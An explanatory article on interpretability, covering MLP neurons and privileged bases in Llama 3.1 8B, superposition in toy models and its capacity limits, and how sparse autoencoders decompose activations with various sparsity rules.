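# Sparse autoencoder features and neurons: how language models arrange concepts in activation space

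## Activations, neurons and directions

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. At every layer, the network holds a long list of numbers for each token, and any information about the text that it uses later must be in those lists. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers stand for. Some study what each of the network's own units, its neurons, responds to. Others train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

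Most recent work has taken the second route because researchers believed that single neurons rarely represent one clear concept. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged that belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, with experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The dispute depends on a few geometric ideas and on the definition of a neuron, which is not fully settled.

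### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers. Before the first layer, the model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer then adds to this vector and passes the result on. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the list of numbers for one token at any one place in the network is called an activation vector.

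Each layer adds to a token's residual stream twice. Attention first adds information from the residual streams of earlier tokens, weighted by how relevant the model computes each of them to be. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) then adds an output computed from only the current token's residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

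The neurons are in the MLP. Write $x$ for the residual stream vector after attention, rescaled to a standard size. The MLP multiplies $x$ by two weight matrices, the gate projection and the up projection, and combines the results:

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and the function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. In Llama, $\sigma$ is the SiLU, $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps very negative ones to nearly zero. The down projection turns $h$ back into a vector of 4,096 numbers, $y$, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

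A neuron is one coordinate of $h$. Suppose that for some token the gate projection gives a neuron the value 2 and the up projection gives it −0.5. The SiLU of 2 is about 1.76, and multiplying by −0.5 gives an activation of about −0.88. If the gate value were −6, the SiLU would return about −0.015 and the neuron would stay close to zero for any ordinary up value. Activations in a gated MLP can therefore be strongly negative as well as positive. In designs with a single input matrix and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, activations could not be negative. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) proposed the gated versions, and Llama uses the one called SwiGLU.

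The output can also be split up neuron by neuron. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it, the MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$y = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots$$

Here $w_u$ is column $u$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, the fixed vector that neuron $u$ adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Each neuron has an input side, which determines when it is active, and an output side, which determines what it adds. An SAE also produces a sum of fixed vectors with varying coefficients, but it learns its own vectors.

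*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 4,096 residual dimensions and 14,336 neurons per layer for the 8B model, or 3.5 neurons per dimension. The model's 32 layers have 458,752 neurons in total.

Usage in the literature is looser than this. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the same model with "4096 neurons per layer", which are residual dimensions. Ferrando and colleagues reserve "neuron" for values that come after a coordinate-wise nonlinearity and call everything else a unit or a dimension. The distinction matters when comparing neurons with SAEs. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of $y$ as neurons when they should have used those of $h$.

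### Bases and directions

A list of two numbers describes an arrow on a plane, and a list of 4,096 numbers describes an arrow in a space with 4,096 axes. A basis is the set of axes that turns the arrow into numbers. Take an arrow that goes 3 units along the first axis and 4 along the second, so that its coordinates are (3, 4). Now tilt the axes. Let the new first axis point along (0.6, 0.8) and the new second axis along (−0.8, 0.6); both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The coordinate on each new axis is the dot product of the arrow with that axis:

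$$3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5, \qquad 3 \times (-0.8) + 4 \times 0.6 = 0$$

The same arrow is (5, 0) in the tilted basis. The arrow hasn't changed, but describing it now takes one nonzero number instead of two. Much of the argument over neurons and SAEs is about a larger version of this, with the added difficulty that the shorter description may not be the one the network's computation follows.

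A direction is an arrow with its length ignored, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, which means the angle between them is small. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, a right angle, and for opposite directions it is −1. Cosine similarity also measures how closely a direction lines up with an axis. The direction (3, 4) has cosine 0.6 with the first axis and 0.8 with the second, so it lies along neither.

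In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any given axis. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 between a learned direction and an axis would therefore be far larger than expected by chance, although it would look like a poor match in two dimensions.

### Why the neurons' axes are special

Any basis can describe the same vector, but the neurons' axes matter because the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron's coordinate separately.

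In a network with no nonlinearity, $y = W_2 W_1 x$, we can insert a rotation $R$ after the first matrix and the reverse rotation before the second without changing the output. The coordinates of the vector in the middle change, so they cannot have had any particular significance. With a ReLU between the matrices, a rotation can change the output. For example, a ReLU maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. In a gated MLP, we can still reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's up weights and halve its output weights, without changing the output, but we cannot in general mix two neurons together.

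Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word "neuron" only for such axes. They add that a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will. It therefore makes sense to ask what a neuron means, though there may be no clear answer.

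The MLP output $y$ and the residual stream have no privileged basis by construction, so there is no architectural reason for any individual dimension to mean anything. Every component reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust all the matrices to compensate without changing what the model computes. The rescaling step before each component has a learned weight per coordinate, but the next matrix can absorb these weights.

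Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual dimensions and found that 20 to 60 dimensions in a typical layer reached extreme values. If the basis were arbitrary, large features should have been spread thinly over all the coordinates. The researchers then trained models with random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The outliers disappeared from the stream and performance was essentially the same, so the outliers were not necessary for performance. The researchers suspected that Adam, the usual training algorithm, caused them, because it rescales each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special.

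Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the suspicion by training a 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't treat the coordinate axes specially. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for bell-shaped data and grows as extreme values become more common. It passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent, at the same final loss. One tiny model trained on children's stories is weak support for the post's word "conclusively", but *S2D* (2026) collects other findings that support the same conclusion. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the MLPs in gated models also contribute, because large gate and up weights drive some neurons to very high activations and large down weights then amplify a few residual dimensions. Unusual values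 in a few dimensions don't show that all 4,096 are meaningful.

### The linear representation hypothesis

SAEs rest on a view of how a model encodes what it has detected. Call a property of the input that the model represents a feature; examples might be "this text is in French" or "this passage mentions a dog". The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an activation vector $v$ is a weighted sum of feature directions:

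$$v = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction for feature $i$, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. If feature 1 is French text and feature 2 is dogs, then $v$ for a French sentence that mentions a dog in passing might be $2d_1 + 0.5d_2$ plus the contributions of other features. Only the last step, from features to activation vector, is linear. The model can use any amount of nonlinear computation to work out from raw text that a sentence is in French.

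The formula combines claims that could be false independently of each other. The central claim is additivity, which means that when two features are present, the model adds their vectors, and a stronger feature contributes a longer vector. The formula also assumes that each feature needs only one direction. Early statements of the hypothesis included this assumption, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work has refuted it, because some features occupy several dimensions at once. Additivity can still hold if small subspaces replace single directions.

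Sparse activity means that nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any given token, because most text is not French and does not mention dogs. The formula doesn't require this. A model could add up thousands of directions that are all active on every token, and the representation would still be linear. SAEs need sparsity as well as linearity because they look for the few directions that account for each vector.

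Elhage and colleagues give reasons in *Toy Models of Superposition* to expect features to be linear. A neuron that matches a template responds more strongly the better the match, so the template acts as a direction and the response as its intensity. A layer begins with a matrix multiplication, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas a feature stored nonlinearly would take several. Simple linear classifiers can also read many properties off activation vectors, and adding a direction to the residual stream can change a model's behaviour in the expected way. Sharkey and colleagues say that these results and the interpretable units that SAEs find support a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are linear. The SAE evidence is the weakest of the three, since an SAE can only return directions. The strong version, that all features are linear, is false for at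 least some models.

### More features than neurons, or more than dimensions

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. For example, researchers have found neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them with directions that overlap slightly.

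Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. With the tilted axes from earlier, a layer might have two neurons and two features, with feature directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). At unit strength, the first feature sets the neurons to 0.6 and 0.8, and the second sets them to −0.8 and 0.6. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there are only as many features as dimensions, and the feature directions are perpendicular, so a rotation recovers both features. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by the feature directions, without reference to neurons.

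The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* adds an example where mixing inputs within neurons is the natural way to compute. A small network can multiply two inputs using the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$, with some neurons tracking $x+y$ and others $x-y$. Someone who varied one input at a time would call all of these neurons polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions.

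The phrase "more features than" is ambiguous in a related way, because the comparison can be with neurons or with dimensions. These counts are the same within $h$, where each neuron is a dimension, but they differ in the residual stream. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which all write into 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular there, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap. If every neuron in a layer were perfectly monosemantic and no two stood for the same feature, the residual stream would receive 14,336 features in 4,096 dimensions. Those features would be in superposition, but people could still interpret the model neuron by neuron.

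So finding more features than residual dimensions is not by itself evidence against neurons. The residual-stream SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for comparison have 32,768 dictionary directions, which is eight times the stream's 4,096 dimensions but only about 2.3 times the number of neurons in one layer. At the top of the model, the stream has received the output of all 32 layers, whose neurons outnumber the dictionary directions by 14 to 1.

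## Superposition: how more features than dimensions can fit

When a model stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular. Measuring one feature then also picks up part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with it, which researchers call interference. Elhage and colleagues studied when storing more features is worth the interference. They used a toy model, a network small enough to inspect completely, and generated the features themselves, so they knew exactly what the network had to store.

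### The toy model

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so $p$ is the fraction of inputs on which a feature is active. The network compresses the list into $d$ numbers, with $d$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

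Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$, so $h$ is a weighted sum of feature directions, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. To read feature $i$ back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$, adds a bias $b_i$, and replaces a negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

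The importance stands for how much a feature would help a real model's predictions.

In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of different importance. When every feature was active on every input, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. With each feature active on 20% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions, no matter how rare the features were.

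The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why the ReLU matters. Shi and colleagues analyze it for features that are either 0 or 1. They give the features the directions +1 and −1, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$, and read them back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one feature is active, both readings are correct. If both are active, they cancel and both readings are zero, but when each feature is active independently with probability $p$, this happens on only a fraction $p^2$ of inputs. The total expected error is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a smaller error whenever $p$ is below one half. For features active 10% of the time, the error is 0.02 instead of 0.1. Even the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare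 the features are, because it cannot discard the negative reading that each feature causes on the other.

Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance of the second feature relative to the first. Depending on importance and sparsity, the trained model represented only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions along its single dimension. The transitions between these outcomes were sharp, and the researchers compared them to phase changes in physics.

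### The pentagon in numbers

Five features, A to E, can be represented in a plane by unit vectors spaced 72° apart, in order around a circle. The dot product is 0.31 between neighbouring vectors and −0.81 between vectors two steps apart. If only A is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 brings the readings for B and E to zero as well, but also lowers A's reading to 0.69.

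| Active features | Dot products for A, B, C, D, E | After the bias of −0.31 and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When the neighbours A and B are active together, each adds 0.31 to the other's reading, which the bias exactly offsets. When A and C are active together, each nearly cancels the other and both add to B's reading. The network then wrongly outputs B and misses A and C.

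Longer directions can correct the low reading of 0.69. With a length of about 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a single feature at full strength has a reading of exactly 1, and its neighbours have readings of 0. Weaker activations still have readings that are too low, and any activation below 0.31 is read as 0. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained by training used a negative bias and longer directions in this way.

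Packing works only because sparsity makes the inputs that cause misreadings rare. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, exactly one feature is active on about 20% of inputs, a non-adjacent pair is active on about 1%, and three or more features are active on only 0.1%. If each feature is active half the time, three or more are active on half of all inputs, and the pentagon is close to useless. No readout could fully fix this, because when all five features are equally active, their directions sum to zero and $h$ is the same as when no feature is active.

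### Shares of a dimension

To study larger cases, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature. The denominator adds up how much every feature, including $i$ itself, projects onto its direction. In the pentagon, this gives $1/(1 + 2 \times 0.31^2 + 2 \times 0.81^2) = 1/2.5$, so each feature has two fifths of a dimension and all five together use exactly two.

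The measured shares clustered at a few fractions, each matching a regular shape: 1/2 for features in opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (eight points in three dimensions, arranged like a cube with one face twisted). Pairs were so effective that the average share stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity.

The 30-dimensional networks mostly combined small shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes do not interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane and a pair along the axis perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle then has a share of 2/3, and each feature in the pair has a share of 1/2. These shares again add up to the number of dimensions, which is the maximum possible total.

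Groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated the basic results, so superposition in this toy model is well established. The shapes depend more on the details of the setup. Redwood found that the phase boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions, and Shi and colleagues note that a related toy model with a different loss favours one large block of overlapping features over many small shapes. Even in the original setup, when one feature of a pentagon was made about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model dropped it and arranged the other four in two pairs. Correlations between features also change the geometry. Elhage and colleagues said the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly specific to their model.

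A network can store more features than it has dimensions and still drop some. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance, distinguishes this partial representation from full representation.

### How many directions are nearly perpendicular

At most $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly so. Suppose we build each direction by setting each of its $d$ coordinates to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ with a coin flip. The dot product of two such directions is an average of $d$ terms that are each +1 or −1, and when $d$ is large the terms mostly cancel. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard inequality for such averages to show that the dot product's absolute value exceeds $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$.

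With $n$ directions there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that at least one pair overlaps too much is below $n^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. As long as this is no more than 1, some set of $n$ directions must satisfy the limit, which gives

$$n = e^{d\mu^2/4}$$

For 4,096 dimensions and a maximum overlap of 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions. This number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions squares it, to about 780 million. Keeping 4,096 dimensions but allowing overlaps of up to 0.2 gives about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

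### How many features a layer can read back

Interference from several active features adds up, so features can be unreadable even when each pair overlaps only slightly. With 20 active features and overlaps of 0.1, interference could reach 2, twice the reading of a feature at full strength. To keep the total error below $\varepsilon$ with $k$ active features, overlaps must stay below $\varepsilon/k$. Since the formula contains $\mu^2$, dividing the allowed overlap by $k$ multiplies the required dimensions by $k^2$. Garg and colleagues use this argument to show that a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log n$ is enough to read any combination of $k$ features with fixed dot products.

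They also prove that one cannot do much better, since any scheme with a linear readout needs on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}$ dimensions. A table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature should have values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere, but its rank is at most $d$ because everything passes through $d$ dimensions. If $d$ is too small, some row must contain many entries that are not close to zero, and activating the corresponding features together makes that row's readout inaccurate.

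Nonlinear decoding needs far fewer dimensions. Classical results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that about $k \log(n/k)$ are enough. The decoder searches all lists of feature values that would produce the observed $h$ for the one with the smallest total activity. With $d$ dimensions, this search could recover a number of features exponential in $d/k$, while the number that can be read linearly grows roughly exponentially in $d/k^2$. A transformer component begins with a matrix multiplication and cannot run such a search in one step. Adding a bias and an activation function barely changes the linear result, even though a ReLU made the difference for two features in one dimension, because the bound covers every combination of active features, including those the ReLU decodes incorrectly.

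That requirement is very strict, and a model might do well enough if it reads typical combinations correctly. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, analyses this case. The directions are random, the set of active features is fixed in advance, and the readings only have to be accurate with high probability. Positive and negative interference then partly cancel, and a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log n$ is enough. Without noise, the condition is

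$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% failure rate, the formula permits 26 active features. The construction by Garg and colleagues guarantees every combination only up to 4. Both numbers are sufficient conditions, so the true limits may be higher.

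The two results are compatible because they guarantee different things. Vompa allows some combinations to fail and assumes that feature strengths are independent of the directions. The paper's numerical tests support the formula's scaling for synthetic random directions with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. A trained model's directions are not random, and training could make common combinations easier to read or rare ones harder.

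All of these results hold $k$ fixed while $n$ grows. Elhage and colleagues point out that in their toy model $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, because every feature is active with the same probability. The capacity therefore grows only in proportion to $d$, though by a larger factor when features are rarer. An exponential number of features can fit only if the additional features are so rare that the number active at once hardly increases. Language may meet this condition to some extent, since models can give facts about minor public figures who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

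Garg and colleagues also show that different features don't need nearly perpendicular directions, contrary to a common simplification. Suppose a model writes "French" as (1, 0) and "dogs" as (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Reading French with the vector (1, −0.75) and dogs with (0, 1.25) recovers both perfectly, because each reading vector is perpendicular to the other feature's writing vector. In high dimensions, many features can be readable even if their writing vectors all point in nearly the same direction. There is less freedom to arrange features this way if all the vectors must have lengths near 1. Without that constraint, a feature can have one direction for writing and a different one for reading, and neither is its "true" direction.

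### Superposition without polysemantic neurons, and the reverse

In the toy model, superposition coexists with monosemantic neurons. The hidden layer stores five features in two dimensions. The five output units count as neurons because they come after a ReLU, and on most inputs each responds to just one feature. A transformer's MLP could in principle read the residual stream in the same way, with a threshold in each neuron filtering out interference.

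Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. A rotation is enough to cause this, as in the earlier example of tilted axes. Training can do so too, even in networks with at least as many neurons as features (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024, as described by Shi and colleagues). Random initialisation sometimes starts two features off on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations can keep them there. A neuron's mixed responses therefore don't show that the layer ran out of dimensions. They may not even be truly mixed, since inputs that look unrelated to a person could fall under one generalization.

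Crowding produces polysemantic neurons in some conditions. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the toy model's hidden layer, which gives the layer a privileged basis, and trained the model with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the other two neurons shared the next three features. Below 4%, the network represented each feature with a pair of neurons, and every neuron belonged to several pairs.

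### Computing in superposition

So far the network only had to store features and return them. An MLP also has to compute new features, using its neurons for the nonlinear step. Elhage and colleagues tested this kind of computation by allowing negative feature values and training a hidden ReLU layer to output the absolute value of each feature. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features.

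The researchers gave the network 100 features. When each feature was active on at least 30% of inputs, each neuron responded to a single feature. As features became rarer, neurons began to respond to several, and when each feature was active on only 0.1% of inputs, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The network could then compute useful approximations for more features than the obvious method allows.

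In between, at around 1%, the network had both kinds of neuron, and the most important features tended to get their own neurons. Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary ones with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features, so someone who looked only at the top examples would conclude that the neuron was monosemantic.

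Some neurons represented two features with uneven weights, which limited the harm from sharing a neuron. Suppose a neuron reads two features with weights 2 and −½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. When the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. When the second feature is −1, the activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to the second output but wrongly adds 0.25 to the first. Nearly all the interference is therefore in the second output, and another neuron can cancel it by making that output negative, which the final ReLU sets to zero.

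Computing features nevertheless requires a larger network than storing them. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that, for certain families of true-or-false functions, a layer can store the answers in a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions. But a network with $m$ neurons can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ of these functions, under assumptions about its depth and parameters. This limit still exceeds the number of neurons, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a proof by Hänni and colleagues that superposition helps networks emulate circuits efficiently. However, counts of nearly perpendicular directions greatly overstate how many features an MLP could compute.

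### From the toy model to language models

The toy model assumes a definite list of sparse features, each a single number along a single direction, and in the basic version the features are also independent. In real text, properties occur together and vary widely in frequency, and some features in language models occupy several dimensions. The toy network's loss also penalises every error in every feature, whereas a language model is trained only to predict the next token and could have a lot of interference that doesn't affect its predictions.

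Elhage and colleagues argued that their model fits observations of real networks. In the vision model InceptionV1, for example, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent rarer features. This evidence is indirect because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to count and compare with the number of dimensions. The researchers expected superposition and the mixture of neuron types to carry over to real models, but were much less confident that the geometry would.

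"Toy Models of Superposition" describes two main ways to deal with superposition. One is to train models without it, which in the toy model requires only a penalty on hidden activations but increases the loss. The other is to search for a model's feature directions after training, as researchers now do with SAEs. This method relies on the toy model's assumptions that features are sparse and that each has one direction, and researchers have to choose the dictionary size without knowing how many features there are.

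## How a sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation

In a language model, unlike in the toy model, researchers have only the activation vectors. They have to work out both the feature directions and how strongly each is present, a problem called dictionary learning. Even when the directions are known, finding the fewest that add up to a given vector is the same hard search as in compressed sensing.

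An SAE estimates all the coefficients with one matrix multiplication, followed by a simple rule that sets most of them to zero, instead of searching for them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues chose this weaker method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) partly because it can handle billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm would recover features that the language model cannot use, since its layers can't run such a search either.

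### From activation to reconstruction

Write $x$ for an activation vector with $d$ numbers and $m$ for the number of latents, which is usually several times larger than $d$. The SAE of Bricken and colleagues processes $x$ in four steps:

1. Subtract a bias $b_d$ from $x$. Training adjusts this bias, which starts at a kind of average of the data, so the latents only have to describe how $x$ differs from a typical activation.
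2. For each latent, take the dot product of the result with the latent's encoder direction and add the latent's own bias. The result is the latent's pre-activation.
3. Apply the activation rule, which sets most latents to zero. In this case the rule is a ReLU.
4. Multiply each latent's decoder direction by its activation, sum the results, and add $b_d$ back.

With the encoder directions as the rows of a matrix $W_e$ and the decoder directions written $d_1$ to $d_m$, this is

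$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_d + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

The list $f$ contains the latents' activations, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Apart from the bias, the second equation has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of features, but this does not establish that the latents are the model's features.

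Each latent has an encoder direction for detecting a feature and a decoder direction for writing it, because these are different tasks. The two directions correspond to the reading and writing vectors in the earlier example of "French" and "dogs", where the writing vectors overlapped but separate reading vectors recovered both features exactly.

Trained SAEs have a similar arrangement. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with nearly the same decoder direction had encoder directions that pointed further apart. This was true, for example, of three latents that respond to different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). In a replication published alongside their paper, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5.

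Researchers can train an SAE on activations from any point in the network. Bricken and colleagues used the neuron activations $h$ of a one-layer transformer, so each coordinate of their decoder directions corresponds to one neuron. Most later SAEs decompose the residual stream or the MLP output $y$, whose coordinates are not neurons.

### The loss

Bricken and colleagues ran their language model on 40 million passages of text, saved the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each, and trained the SAE on about 8 billion of these vectors. The language model's weights stay fixed during this training. For each vector, the loss is

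$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_m)$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight $\lambda$ the trainer chooses. Feature activations can't be negative, so their sum equals their L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values.

Without the sparsity penalty, an SAE could reconstruct every possible vector perfectly without finding any meaningful features. In 4,096 dimensions, it would need only 8,192 latents, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis, and these would just copy the vector's coordinates. A ReLU alone doesn't prevent this. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that it removes negative values but leaves small positive ones.

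A more direct penalty would count the active latents. But a small change in a latent's activation almost never changes the count, so the count gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust the weights. The sum of activations is a usable substitute because it falls steadily as any active latent weakens.

Training can lower the substitute penalty without reducing the number of active latents. If it halves every latent's activation and doubles the length of every decoder direction, the penalty halves but the reconstruction stays the same. To prevent this, trainers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

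The loss does not depend on what the language model does with $x$ afterwards. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage, because a latent's effects on the model's output can then serve as an independent check. However, this also means that an SAE could learn patterns in the text that have no role in the model's computation. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) finetuned some SAEs with an extra loss term that penalises changes in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

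### How the activation rules choose latents

The L1 penalty lowers the activations of latents that should be active as well as removing those that shouldn't. Take a latent whose direction is perpendicular to the others in use, and let $a$ be the activation that would fit best without a penalty. The part of the loss that depends on this latent is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

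With $\lambda = 0.2$, an activation that should be 1 becomes 0.9, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. Researchers call this effect shrinkage.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, these activations were higher on average than the encoder's. Using them closed only part of the gap to the researchers' own method, so L1 training must also have led to worse directions or a worse choice of latents.

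A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. This enforces sparsity without a penalty that would also shrink the activations, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. Researchers can set the number of active latents directly instead of tuning the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ to reach it. The disadvantage is that every token gets the same number, whether it is a comma or a word that depends on a long and complicated context.

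BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the $Bk$ largest pre-activations across a whole batch of $B$ tokens, so some tokens get more than $k$ latents and others fewer. This makes a token's latents depend on the other tokens in its batch. According to Barez and colleagues, BatchTopK SAEs avoid this after training by switching to a single fixed threshold for all latents.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which training adjusts. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero:

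$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

McDougall and colleagues combine this rule with a penalty on the number of active latents. Ordinary gradient descent can't minimize that number directly, so they approximate the gradient using pre-activations very close to a threshold, where a small shift would switch a latent on or off.

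The table shows the result of applying each rule to the pre-activations of four latents on two tokens. The pre-activations are 5, 4, 3 and 0.4 for token 1; for token 2, they are 2, 0.5, 0.3 and −1.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 4, 3, 0.4 | 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0 |
| TopK with $k = 2$ | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK with $k = 2$ | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds 1, 1, 3.5 and 0.2 | 5, 4, 0, 0.4 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

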